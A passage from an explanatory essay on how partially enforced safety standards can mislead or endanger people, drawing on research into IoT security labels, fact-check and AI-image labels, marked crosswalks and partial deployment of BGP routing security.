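An expiry date on a device label can also mislead people. The FCC decided against printing one on the Cyber Trust Mark, partly because earlier research found that British consumers were confused about what the date meant and Australians thought the device would stop working on that date. A camera whose security support has ended may work well for years while becoming steadily easier to hack. The FCC will instead put the end of the support period in the online register, where fewer people are likely to see it.

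Labels seem to change what people choose. In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay*, Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) asked British consumers to choose between imaginary devices that differed in price, features and security label. People were more likely to pick a device with a label than one without, unless the label implied weak security. For two of the labels, they would pay as much for security as for premium features.

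People may overstate how much they would pay when a choice is hypothetical. To address this, *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues, 2023) gave 180 participants a financial reason to answer honestly. The participants were still willing to pay significantly more for devices with better security and privacy. They placed the least value on requiring a second proof of identity at login, mainly because they found it inconvenient, even though it is among the more effective ways to stop someone with a stolen password.

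People also understand many of the details on a label. In *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers' Risk Perception and Willingness to Purchase IoT Devices?* (2021), Emami-Naeini and colleagues showed 1,371 people separate pieces of information, such as whether the maker sold users' data. Participants generally saw more risk in the descriptions that experts considered riskier. That is encouraging for detailed labels, but it is little evidence of how buyers read a single shield on a box, which leaves them to fill in the details themselves.

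There is less evidence on misplaced trust. Johnson and colleagues concluded from participants' written comments that the labels did not create a false sense of security, but the participants never took a device home. To find out whether a label makes people careless, researchers would have to compare how often owners of labelled and unlabelled cameras change the password, install updates and keep the camera out of the bedroom.

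### Breaches and insurance claims

The British government has cited insurance data showing that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls in place make 92% fewer claims. The difference may partly reflect the kind of organisation that gets certified.

An invented example shows how large that effect could be. Suppose that 1% of careful companies and 5% of careless ones make a claim each year, and that certification has no effect on claims. If 80% of certified companies are careful but only 20% of the others are, 1.8% of certified companies make a claim each year, compared with 4.2% of the others. The certified companies' rate is 57% lower, even though certification prevented no claims.

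Carelessness alone probably can't explain a 92% gap. Even if every certified company were careful and every other company careless, the careless ones would have to claim at least 12.5 times as often as the careful ones. Size might explain more of the gap, because a company with 200 employees has many more accounts to attack than a consultancy with two. Some small British companies also get free insurance with their certificate. If the figure includes them, a few may not have claimed because they forgot they were insured.

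Organisations that did not choose certification provide a better test. The wealth manager St. James's Place required the small advisory businesses in its network to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and reported about 80% fewer security incidents afterwards. Since these businesses had to take part, the drop cannot be explained only by careful ones volunteering. However, any other security measures introduced at the same time could have contributed, and there was no comparison group.

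There is also direct evidence that the controls work. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019) examined real weaknesses in small companies' networks and found that the Cyber Essentials controls dealt with most of those that attackers could exploit remotely with common tools. The controls would do less against an attacker who has special skills or has bribed an employee.

Other certifiers publish good results that are harder to interpret. HITRUST, an American body that certifies information security mainly in health care, reported breaches in 0.59% of its certified environments in 2024. An environment may be just one of a company's systems, so this figure isn't comparable with the share of companies that suffer a breach. It also comes without a matched group of uncertified systems for comparison.

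Verizon (2015) noted in its *PCI Compliance Report* that none of the companies it had investigated after a theft of card data in the previous ten years had been fully compliant with the payment industry's security standard at the time. This does not prove that the standard works, because investigators who know that a break-in happened will look hard for a violation, and a standard with hundreds of detailed requirements gives them plenty of chances to find one. More usefully, Verizon also found that fewer than a third of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing an assessment. An annual certificate can thus be out of date for much of the year, even if the assessor did the job properly.

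Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how often hackers break into labelled and unlabelled devices, so the argument that labels help relies on known attacks. In 2016, malicious software called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices by trying about 60 common combinations of username and password. A rule against universal default passwords, such as the one at the first level of Singapore's labelling scheme, would have stopped most of these takeovers.

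### Whether each mark does more good than harm

Cyber Essentials has the best evidence of a net benefit. The figures on claims and incidents cover what happened after certification, so they already include any harm from managers or staff who became less careful because they had a certificate. The true benefit is probably smaller than 92%. Nobody has measured whether customers share data too freely with certified companies.

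No one has measured whether Singapore's labelling scheme reduces or increases harm. It seems likely to have a net benefit for routers, because even the lowest level removes an easy route of attack and owners did little to protect themselves before. The benefit is less certain for other devices with a first-level label, because the only assurance is the manufacturer's own declaration and buyers may think they are getting more.

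The American Cyber Trust Mark is not yet in use, and the main cybersecurity duties behind the European CE mark are a year away, so there is no evidence of net harm or net benefit from either as a cybersecurity label. The American mark involves more outside testing, but the European one will apply to nearly every connected product, so it should leave fewer insecure products on the market even if shoppers misunderstand it.

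The padlock is the only one of these marks that researchers have shown to be widely misread, but the evidence does not establish net harm. Encryption protected everyone who used it, including people who had never noticed the icon. Some users surely trusted a phishing site because of its padlock, but no study has measured how many did, or how many of them would have been fooled without it.

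## What people infer when a warning label is missing

Some safety schemes mark the bad items instead of the good ones. Chrome's "Not secure" notice works this way, and so do the warnings that social media companies attach to false news stories and AI-generated pictures. Such a scheme is partly enforced if many items that deserve a warning don't have one. People who have seen the warnings may then assume that an item without one has been approved.

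When only some items carry a warning label, people can come to trust the unlabeled ones more. Researchers call this the implied truth effect for news and the implied authenticity effect for AI images. Safety caps may similarly have made parents careless with uncapped medicines. A chatbot that refuses some dangerous requests could also lead users to assume that the answers it does give are safe.

### Why a missing warning is evidence

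*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) models a reader who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. She starts with estimates of how likely a headline is to be true, how likely fact-checkers are to have examined it, and how often they make mistakes. If the headline has no warning, either nobody has checked it or a fact-checker found nothing wrong. She can't tell which, but the chance that it passed a check makes her somewhat more confident that it is true, whatever estimates she started with.

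A simplified version shows how large the rise should be. Let p be the fraction of headlines that are true, and let f be the label coverage, meaning the fraction of false headlines that get a warning. If fact-checkers never tag a true headline by mistake, the chance that an untagged headline is true is

p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose 50 of 100 headlines are false and fact-checkers tag 15 of the false ones, or 30%. Of the 85 untagged headlines, 50 (59%) are true. If fact-checkers tagged only 5% of the false headlines, 51% of the untagged ones would be true.

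A reader who knows what share of false headlines get tagged is right to draw this inference, and the warnings still help her on balance. She stops believing the 15 tagged headlines and thinks each of the other 35 false ones has a 59% chance of being true. Her average belief in false headlines falls from 50% to 41%.

A reader who overestimates how many false headlines get tagged can end up worse off than if there were no tags. Suppose she thinks that fact-checkers catch 90% of false headlines when they really catch 30%. She then gives every untagged headline a 91% chance of being true, and her average belief in false headlines rises from 50% to 64%.

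Let b be the coverage she believes in. Her average belief in false headlines is (1 − f) × p / [1 − b(1 − p)], which is higher than p, her belief without any warnings, when

f < b(1 − p)

If half of all headlines are true, warnings mislead the reader on balance only if the real coverage is less than half of what she thinks it is. If 90% are true, the real coverage has to be less than a tenth of what she thinks. So a reader who reasons this way is hard to mislead on a feed where nearly every headline is true. Real readers may not reason this way, and the calculation also assumes that the reader completely disbelieves any headline with a warning.

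### Experiments with false headlines

Pennycook and colleagues tested the prediction on 5,271 Americans in 2017. Each person rated the accuracy of 24 news headlines, 12 true and 12 fabricated. One group saw no warnings. For the other group, six of the fabricated headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election.

In their later experiment, they asked 1,568 social media users which headlines they would consider sharing. This time the warning was a red "FALSE" stamped across the picture, and it appeared on 12 of the 16 false headlines each person saw.

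| | No warnings on any headline | Headline with a warning | Headline without one, where others had warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rating of false headlines (0 to 1) | 0.220 | 0.187 | 0.229 |
| Accuracy rating of true headlines (0 to 1) | 0.530 | – | 0.542 |
| Would share false headlines | 29.8% | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| Would share true headlines | 40.9% | – | 44.5% |

In both experiments, people trusted or shared headlines without a warning more when other headlines had one. Pennycook and colleagues estimated that this increase was about a third as large as the decrease for headlines with a warning. In the raw sharing figures for false headlines alone, it was nearly half as large.

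The warnings still did more good than harm in the experiments because coverage was high. The average rating of all false headlines fell from 0.220 to about 0.208, and the proportion that people would share fell from 29.8% to about 21%.

People in the sharing experiment also had a good reason to trust the unstamped headlines. They were told that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines, and that those without a stamp were either unchecked or true. Of the 20 unstamped headlines that each person saw, 16 were true, compared with half of all 32, but nobody could pick out the four false ones. Afterwards, 38% of this group said they thought the unstamped headlines had been checked and had passed.

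Another group in the same experiment saw "TRUE" stamps on 12 of the 16 true headlines as well. This made it clear that nobody had checked the unstamped headlines, so under Bayes' rule a missing stamp was no reason to trust a headline more than usual. Only 16% of this group thought that the unstamped headlines had passed a check, and the implied truth effect disappeared. The group was slightly less willing to share unstamped false headlines than people who saw no stamps, at 26.9% compared with 29.8%.

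The "TRUE" stamps also made people less willing to share true headlines that nobody had checked. A small local paper that fact-checkers never look at could lose readers as a result.

The participants in these surveys only said what they would share. Other researchers have not always found the effect. The review *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022) describes an experiment in which fact-check labels did not change people's belief in unlabelled headlines. The effect in Pennycook and colleagues' accuracy experiment was only about a hundredth of the rating scale, which a smaller experiment could easily miss.

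On a real platform, a story is least likely to have a warning when it is new. Pennycook and colleagues note that a leaked email from 2017 indicated that Facebook took more than three days to tag a story after fact-checkers had disputed it. Until then, the story circulates without a warning beside older stories that have one. Fact-checkers also tend to tag only blatant fabrications, so a slanted account of a real event may gain credibility from the tags on other stories.

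### Experiments with AI images

The label "AI-generated" is less informative than the label "FALSE". It describes how somebody made a picture, not whether the event in it took place. People can illustrate a true story with an AI picture or put a false caption on a genuine photograph.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 Instagram-style posts. Six contained genuine news photographs, and six contained pictures made or altered with AI, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. A control group saw no labels. For everyone else, three of the six AI pictures, chosen at random, were labeled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". After each post, participants rated how likely it was that the event had really happened.

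A label lowered belief in a picture by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 standard deviations. The two label wordings worked equally well. Seeing labels on some pictures raised belief in unlabelled ones by 0.019, about a fifth of the direct effect.

Most of this spillover may have been harmless. When Pawelczyk and colleagues looked at the two kinds of picture separately, belief rose by 0.024 for genuine photographs, which was statistically significant, and by 0.011 for unlabelled AI pictures, which was not. They warn that the experiment was too small to show whether the two increases really differ. The participants were also young and good with the internet, and only four were 65 or older.

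*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two much larger experiments, in which 11,044 respondents in total judged political news posts. Partial labelling again made unlabelled content seem more authentic. The labels also made people less willing to believe and share posts whose claims were true, presumably because they took "AI-generated" to mean "false".

The evidence is less consistent than these results suggest. Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong's *It Works When It Works* (2025) found almost no overall change in how people judged unlabelled AI images after seeing labelled ones. The paper attributes this to two effects that cancelled out. The labels implied that other pictures were authentic, but they also reminded people that fakes were circulating, which made them more suspicious of everything. This explanation is less certain than the null result, because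 two opposing effects are harder to measure than their total. If it is right, either effect could be stronger on a real platform, depending on how often people see labels and how alarming the labels look.

Complete coverage would not solve the whole problem. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) showed 1,354 people in Europe and the United States 24 posts, pairing true and false claims with human-made and AI-generated images in every combination. One group saw no labels. Another saw labels on every AI image and no others. In the last group, a third of the posts were mislabelled, so some AI images had no label and some human-made ones did.

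Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that the two labelled groups were better than the unlabelled group at rejecting false claims with AI images, but worse at rejecting false claims with human-made images. The labelled groups also wrongly rejected more true claims with AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut for judging whether a claim was true, much as many people took the browser padlock to mean that a site was honest.

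### How AI labels reach a picture, and how often they do

Many AI labels depend on a technical standard called Content Credentials. An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), oversees the standard. Its members include Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. When an AI tool makes a picture, it can add a record to the file that names the tool and lists any later edits. A cryptographic signature lets software detect whether somebody has changed the record. Cameras can add the same kind of record to genuine photographs, so the standard could also support something like the "TRUE" stamps.

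The signature doesn't stop anyone from removing the record entirely. A screenshot doesn't include it, and some websites discard such data when a user uploads a file. A viewer sees a label only if the AI tool adds the record, the file keeps it, and the platform reads it and displays the label.

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test of this chain. Reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, checked that it had Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was "altered or synthetic", in a description they had to click to open.

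In a larger audit in October 2025, the online publication Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, which had all promised to label such content. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of the posts, about 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with the tool in its own app. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps to lead work on the standard, told Indicator that many platforms read the records but sometimes used them only internally.

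By March 2026 every platform except Instagram had improved. Indicator's second audit used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the test posts, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105. The AI tools caused part of the failure, because Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to pictures from its own meta.ai site.

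These audits probably overstate how often deceptive pictures carry a label. Indicator used well-known tools from companies that had promised to mark their output, and it wasn't trying to hide anything. A propagandist can choose a tool that adds no record, or remove the record by taking a screenshot.

### The break-even coverage

The experiments and the audits together give a rough idea of when partial labelling backfires. Let W be the fall in belief when a false item has a label, and I the rise in belief when it has none but other items do. At coverage f, labels change average belief in false items by

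(1 − f)I − fW

This is a rise, and so a harm, when

f < I / (W + I)

If I is a fifth of W, as in the German experiment, the break-even coverage is one sixth, or about 17%. If I is a third of W, as Pennycook and colleagues estimated for headlines, the break-even coverage is a quarter. They put it at one third, which doesn't follow from that ratio, though the raw sharing figures for false headlines do give 32%.

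The table shows the change in average belief in AI pictures under three estimates of the spillover, using Indicator's figures for March 2026. Changes are percentages of W, so −100% would mean that every AI picture had a label. The lowest estimate uses only the spillover onto AI pictures in the German experiment, which was 12% of W and not statistically significant.

| Platform | Coverage | I is 12% of W | I is a fifth of W | I is a third of W |
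|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, Pinterest | 67% | −63% | −60% | −56% |
| YouTube | about 50% | −44% | −40% | −33% |
| TikTok | about 33% | −25% | −20% | −11% |
| Instagram | 14% | −4% | +3% | +14% |

Four of the five platforms are above the break-even point under all three estimates. Instagram falls just below it if the spillover is a fifth of the direct effect, but the harm would be tiny. With W at 0.09, a rise of 3% of W is less than 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the lowest estimate, Instagram's labels do slightly more good than harm. Its coverage is also uncertain because, with only 105 posts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 22%.

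The calculation is only an illustration, mainly because Pawelczyk and colleagues measured both effects at 50% coverage. Someone who sees labels on one in seven AI pictures has less reason to think the rest have passed a check than someone who sees labels on half of them, so the spillover may be smaller on Instagram than in the experiment. Pennycook and colleagues likewise expect a weaker effect where people believe most headlines go unchecked.

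The Bayesian model supports the same conclusion. If a tenth of the pictures on a feed are fake and the platform labels 14% of those, the labels reduce belief in fakes on average, even for a user who thinks the platform catches every fake. If half the pictures are fake instead, the labels increase average belief in fakes for any user who thinks the platform catches more than about 29% of them.

The formula also leaves out genuine photographs. When labels on other pictures make people more confident that a real event took place, those people are better informed. On a feed with many more genuine pictures than fake ones, this could be the labels' largest effect.

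However, the average gives every fake the same weight, regardless of how harmful it is. If the unlabelled fakes mostly come from people who set out to deceive, a small rise in belief in those could matter more than a large fall in belief in harmless pictures whose makers didn't hide their origin. Nobody in these experiments lost money or changed a vote, so they can't show how much either change in belief matters.

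### What the law now requires

Both of Indicator's audits tested voluntary promises. The European Union has since made some labelling compulsory through Article 50 of its AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use AI to produce deepfakes, or text on matters of public interest, have had to label them clearly, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Text is exempt if a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

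Companies that provide AI generators must also mark the output in a form that software can read. This duty began on the same day for new systems, but a July amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply.

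A mark that only software can read doesn't help viewers until a platform displays it. According to *AI Act update*, a guide from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, Article 50 of the AI Act divides its duties between companies that provide AI systems and companies that use them. A social network that only hosts someone else's picture falls into neither group, so the Act could greatly increase the number of marked files without similarly increasing the number of labels people see.

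China's rules go further, as Pawelczyk and colleagues describe. Since September 2025 they have required both visible labels and hidden data on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. They penalise removing a label or labelling human-made content as AI-generated, and they cover the platforms that share content as well as the companies that provide the AI tools. Penalising false labels makes sense because, in the experiments, a wrong label made people doubt things that were true.

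Laws like these should raise coverage, but they may raise people's expectations faster. The headline of Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU* (2026) is accurate, but someone who reads only the headline might conclude that any picture without a label is genuine. By the Bayesian condition, if half the pictures on a feed are fake and the platform labels fewer than half of the fakes, a person who believes that coverage is complete is worse off than with no labels. In March, LinkedIn and Pinterest were above that level, YouTube was close to it, and TikTok and Instagram were well below it. If only a tenth of the pictures are fake, 10% coverage would be enough, and all five platforms had reached that before the European duties began.

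## New hazards created when only some parties comply

Partial compliance can lead people to misjudge a risk, as when someone takes an unlabelled fake for a genuine picture. It can also endanger people who misjudge nothing and take as much care as before, because a rule that only some parties follow can create more danger than one that everyone follows or no one does. This can happen on roads where only some drivers stop for pedestrians, and on the internet, where only some networks check the routes they receive.

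### Marked crossings on busy roads

According to the engineering firm Kittelson (2022), pedestrians in many American states have the right of way at any intersection that connects sidewalks on opposite sides of the road, with or without painted lines. The lines reinforce this rule, but most drivers still ignore it. In a Chicago test described by the Safe Routes Partnership, 5% of drivers stopped at unmarked crossings, 18% at crossings with two painted lines, and 61% at crossings with extra features such as flashing beacons or a raised surface. A painted crossing is therefore a partly enforced standard, in which q is the fraction of drivers who stop. The baseline is the same crossing without paint.

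In 1972, Bruce Herms reported that marked crossings in San Diego had about twice as many crashes as unmarked ones, after allowing for the number of pedestrians. He suggested that the lines gave people a false sense of security. But Streetsblog USA's *Traffic engineers still rely on a flawed 1970s study to refuse crosswalks* (2016) points out that he had not studied why pedestrians behaved as they did.

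The Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Effects of Marked Versus Unmarked Crosswalks at Uncontrolled Locations* (2005) describes a much larger comparison, covering five years of crashes at 1,000 marked crossings and 1,000 similar unmarked ones. None had a traffic signal or stop sign for approaching cars. Crash rates were about the same on two-lane roads and on wider roads with up to 12,000 vehicles a day. Above that level, marked crossings had higher crash rates on multilane roads without a raised median, which is a kerbed strip in the middle where people can wait. Raised medians made both kinds of crossing safer, but marked ones still had higher crash rates than unmarked ones once traffic exceeded 15,000 vehicles a day.

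The agency found the same pattern as Herms on busy multilane roads, so Streetsblog USA is only partly right that later research, including the agency's, refuted Herms.

The comparison can't prove that paint caused the extra crashes. Cities don't mark crossings at random, and residents often ask for lines where a road already seems dangerous. The researchers adjusted for traffic, pedestrian numbers, lanes and medians, but the marked sites may have been more dangerous in some other way.

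### When one driver stops and the next does not

Marked and unmarked crossings differed most clearly in a type of crash that traffic engineers call a "multiple threat". A driver stops to let someone cross a road with several lanes, and the stopped car blocks the view between the pedestrian and a second driver coming up in the next lane. The second driver keeps going and hits the pedestrian as she emerges from in front of the first car. Of the 188 pedestrian crashes at marked crossings, 33 happened this way, compared with none of the 41 at unmarked crossings. If this type had accounted for the same share of crashes at both, there would have been about seven at unmarked crossings.

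A pedestrian may be as careful as she would be anywhere else, but her care protects her less when one driver stops for her and another doesn't, because the stopped car blocks her view. If neither driver had stopped, she could have waited for a gap, and if both had, she could have crossed safely.

A simple model shows how this hazard depends on compliance. Suppose that each driver stops with probability y, whatever the others do. The driver in the near lane stops and the one in the next lane does not with probability

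y(1 − y)

At the Chicago rates, the chance of this hazard is about 5% at unmarked crossings, 15% at painted ones and 24% at those with extra features. It peaks at 25% when half of drivers stop and falls to 5% when 95% do. Better compliance therefore increases this particular hazard until half of drivers comply, and then reduces it.

Flashing beacons can make a pedestrian easier to notice, and a driver who sees another car stop may stop too, so the model does not imply that crossings with beacons are the most dangerous. Painting the stop line farther back can also help, because a car that stops there blocks less of the view.

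Multiple-threat crashes explain only part of the difference between marked and unmarked crossings. The table divides the crashes by type. Its last column is a rough calculation from the agency's pedestrian counts, in which 66.1% of people used the marked crossings, and is not adjusted for road type.

| What happened | Crashes at marked crossings | Crashes at unmarked crossings | Rate per pedestrian at marked crossings, relative to unmarked |
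|---|---|---|---|
| A driver going straight failed to yield | 78 | 13 | 3.1 times |
| A driver was turning or merging | 36 | 5 | 3.7 times |
| One driver stopped and another did not | 33 | 0 | – |
| The pedestrian stepped or ran in front of a car | 41 | 23 | 0.9 times |
| All crashes | 188 | 41 | 2.4 times |

If the marked crossings had had the same crash rate as the unmarked ones, they would have had about 80 crashes instead of 188. Multiple-threat crashes account for 33 of the 108 extra crashes, or about 30%.

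### Whether the lines make pedestrians careless

The rate of crashes in which a pedestrian stepped or ran in front of a car was slightly lower at marked crossings, which suggests that painted lines do not make people reckless. This evidence is weak, because police officers decide who was at fault, often rely on the driver's account, and may be more willing to blame the driver when there are lines on the road. Also, a pedestrian who looks carefully but wrongly expects a car to stop would probably be counted in the first row of the table.

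The Federal Highway Administration's *Pedestrian Crosswalk Case Studies* (2001) tested this more directly by observing pedestrians at 11 intersections in four cities before and after the crossings were painted or improved. When no vehicle was coming, the share of people who looked for traffic from the kerb fell from 66.7% to 54.5%, but the share who looked while crossing rose from 74.5% to 85.2%. At least 95% looked at one point or the other, both before and after. When a vehicle was coming, the lines made no significant difference to how often people looked.

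These results are evidence against the idea that marked crossings make people careless. However, the researchers studied fairly narrow, slow streets and limited their conclusion to such places, whereas the extra crashes happened on busy multilane roads. An observer on the sidewalk also cannot tell what a pedestrian expects a driver to do.

Later research in the San Francisco Bay Area points the other way. *The Marked Crosswalk Dilemma* (Mitman, Ragland and Zegeer, 2008) compared behaviour at marked and unmarked crossings. *Driver/Pedestrian Behavior at Marked and Unmarked Crosswalks in the Tahoe Basin* (Mitman, Cooper and colleagues, 2010) reports that pedestrians in that study were more cautious at unmarked crossings, while drivers were more likely to yield at marked ones. A follow-up around Lake Tahoe produced largely similar results.

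The difference in caution could be risk compensation, but pedestrians who know that drivers rarely stop at an unmarked crossing also have good reason to be more careful there. The 2008 study also compared different crossings, so its results may partly reflect where cities choose to put the lines. Herms's explanation remains possible on wide roads, but nobody has shown that it is the main cause of the extra crashes.

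The evidence on drivers is also mixed. The before-and-after study found no change in how often they yielded, but drivers in Chicago and the Bay Area yielded more at marked crossings. On wide roads, the lines probably lead some drivers to stop, because a multiple-threat crash can happen only after a driver has stopped. Mitman and her colleagues found that multiple-threat situations arose most often at marked crossings in the Bay Area, though they saw fewer around Lake Tahoe.

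### Who uses the marked crossings

The Federal Highway Administration suggested another explanation, that crosswalk lines attract older people and children to dangerous roads. On multilane roads, 81% of older adults and 76% of young children used the marked crossings. Pedestrians aged 65 and over had more crashes than their numbers would predict in almost every situation the researchers examined.

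An invented example suggests that age can explain only a small part of the difference in crash rates. Suppose that people over 64 make up 12% of those using marked crossings and 6% of those using unmarked ones, and that they are four times as likely as everyone else to have a crash. The average rate at marked crossings would then be about 1.15 times the rate at unmarked ones, far below the 2.4 times in the table. Children would not explain much more, because the study found no clear excess of crashes among them.

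A painted crossing can increase the number of crashes without increasing the crash rate at that spot. An older man who used to walk to the traffic signal at the next corner and now crosses at the painted lines runs more risk than before, even if he is no more likely to be hit there than anyone else his age. Nobody has measured how often this happens on busy roads. On the narrower streets in the before-and-after study, the lines led more people to cross inside the marked area but did not significantly increase the total number crossing.

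Some American cities have responded to these studies by removing painted crossings or refusing to install new ones. Mitman, Ragland and Zegeer object that this makes it unacceptably hard to get around on foot. The Federal Highway Administration instead recommended combining the paint with stronger measures, such as traffic signals, raised medians and road changes that slow cars.

### How false routes spread on the internet

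The internet consists of more than 77,000 networks, run separately by internet providers, companies, universities and other organisations. Each network tells its neighbours which blocks of internet addresses it can reach. The neighbours add their own identifying numbers to this announcement and pass it on, so a distant network receives a list of the networks that its traffic would cross. The rules for these exchanges are called the Border Gateway Protocol, or BGP.

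BGP has no built-in way to check whether an announcement is true. In a hijack, a network falsely claims someone else's addresses, and any network that accepts the claim sends the hijacker the traffic meant for those addresses. The hijacker can then read, alter or discard the traffic, and some hijackers have stolen cryptocurrency this way.

Network operators have two main defences. With route origin validation, the owner of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce it, and other networks can then filter out announcements that contradict the record. Path security goes further by having each network sign an announcement before passing it on, so that nobody can invent a link. But this secures a route only if every network along it has adopted path security. Networks that have adopted it must still accept unsigned routes, or they would lose contact with the parts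 of the internet that have not.

### Secure routes that expose a neighbour

In *BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (2013), Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira simulated attacks on a map of about 39,000 real networks. They assumed that origin validation was in place everywhere, so an attacker could no longer claim to own the target's addresses. It could still claim a direct link to the target and so offer a short route that other networks might choose.

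In one example, customers of a small Polish internet provider want to reach Pandora, a music-streaming company. Before anyone adopts path security, the provider has two routes to choose from. The genuine route, through a larger provider, takes three steps from network to network, while the attacker's false route appears to take five. The Polish provider's equipment picks the shorter route, so the attack fails.

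The larger provider then adopts path security and switches to a secure route to Pandora. That route takes five steps instead of two, so the genuine route from the Polish company now takes six. The false route still appears to take five, and the Polish company, which has not adopted path security, cannot tell that it is false. Its equipment again picks the shorter route, which now sends the traffic to the attacker.

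The Polish company followed the same rule in both cases, but another company's precaution made that rule a bad one. Nobody at the Polish company became careless or relied on a protection that was missing.

A network can also expose its neighbours to an attack by switching to a secure route that costs more. Networks usually prefer routes through customers, who pay them, to routes through providers, whom they have to pay. They also generally offer routes through providers only to their customers. In another of the simulations, an Australian network switches to a secure route through its provider and stops offering a neighbouring network a route, which leaves that neighbour with only the attacker's false one.

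Adoption can also protect networks that have not adopted the standard. In the Pandora simulation, the American carrier Cogent at first accepts the false route, and so does a US Defense Department network that depends on Cogent. When Cogent adopts path security, it switches to a genuine route, and the Defense Department network becomes safe without making any changes itself.

Lychev and colleagues found that path security protected many more networks than it exposed. When about half of all networks adopted it and ranked security above everything else, the share of networks that avoided an attack rose by about 24 percentage points, even after accounting for the relatively few networks that became worse off.

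The harm to bystanders depends on how operators rank security against cost and distance. Lychev and colleagues proved that bystanders cannot be harmed if operators rank security third, using it only to choose between routes that are equally good on cost and distance. Ranking security first or second can harm bystanders, but ranking it third offers the least protection. It can raise the share of networks that avoid an attack by at most 15 percentage points, however many networks adopt path security. Ranking security third was also the most popular policy in a survey of 100 operators, with 41% saying they would do so, while 20% would rank it second and 10% would rank it first.

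Routes may also fail to return to normal after a broken link is restored if operators rank security inconsistently. In one simulated example, a Swedish network puts cost before security and a Norwegian one puts security first. After a link elsewhere fails and comes back, the two networks stay on their changed routes because each one's choice now depends on the other's. Lychev and colleagues proved that routes always settle into a single stable pattern if all networks that adopt path security rank it the same way.

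### Filtering that hides a hijack

Path security is still only planned in these simulations, but many networks already use route origin validation (ROV) to filter out false announcements. *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when only some networks use it.

Suppose network A's traffic to an address goes through B and then C to reach the address's rightful owner. A hijacker falsely announces that address. B filters out the false route, so it never reaches A, but C does not filter and accepts it. A's traffic still goes through B to C, but C now sends it to the hijacker. A's operators see only the genuine route in their records, so they have no sign that anything is wrong.

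Chen and colleagues found a real case in early 2025. The Singaporean provider SingNet owned a large block of addresses, and a Philippine company, Innove Communications, was announcing a small part of it without authorisation. SEACOM, an African network, had filtered out the unauthorised route, but its traffic passed through the Italian carrier TI Sparkle, which had accepted the route. When the researchers traced data from SEACOM, it ended up at Innove. This was probably a mistake rather than an attack, because SingNet's parent company is the main shareholder of Innove's parent.

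To estimate how often this could happen, Chen and colleagues calculated routes across the whole internet as of March 2025, when they counted about 7,300 filtering networks, roughly one in ten. They considered every combination of sender, address owner and hijacker. The table shows the outcomes for hijackers who announce a small block inside someone else's larger one, as Innove did. Such hijacks are especially effective because network equipment follows the most specific announcement it has.

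| Outcome per 100 random attempts | No filtering | Filtering by about a tenth of networks |
|---|---|---|
| Hijack succeeds, and the sender has received the false route | 98.6 | 41.9 |
| Hijack succeeds, but the sender has not received the false route | 0 | 14.1 |
| Hijack fails | 1.4 | 44.0 |

Partial filtering cuts successful hijacks from 98.6 to 56 per 100 attempts, but it hides a quarter of those that remain. When the hijacker announces exactly the same block as the owner, hidden hijacks succeed only 0.2% of the time.

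Chen and colleagues write that the 14.1% risk "arises solely due to ROV deployment", meaning the use of route origin validation. Deployment does cause the concealment, but they explain elsewhere that the same hijacks would be possible without filtering, because removing filters only helps false routes to spread. Without filtering, the senders would be able to see the hijacks. Partial filtering therefore differs from partial path security, which can expose a network to an attack that it would otherwise have avoided.

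### How much lost visibility matters

Hidden hijacks may do more damage than visible ones because they take longer to discover. Suppose that a visible hijack does one unit of damage on average and a hidden one does h units. Without filtering, 100 attempts do 98.6 units of damage. With partial filtering, they do 41.9 + 14.1h. Filtering therefore makes things worse only if

h > (98.6 − 41.9) / 14.1

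which is about 4. If damage grows in proportion to time, and operators usually stop a visible hijack within six hours, a hidden one would have to last more than a day on average.

Some last much longer than that. Chen and colleagues identified 110 distinct potential incidents in two months, of which 76 lasted a week or less and 17 lasted more than a month. But more than half of the 110, including 14 of the 17 longest, looked like the result of poor network management and may have done little damage. Chen and colleagues did not measure how long visible hijacks last, so we cannot say whether hidden ones do four times as much harm.

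A visible hijack is also less harmful than a hidden one only if someone notices it and responds. Operators who never look for false routes lose nothing when those routes disappear from view. The change hurts careful operators, whose monitoring software now has less information to check. They can still look for hijacks by tracing where their data goes or by comparing their routes with those of other networks, but the evidence may be hard to find. More than 40% of the incidents were each visible from only one of the study's roughly 370 observation points.

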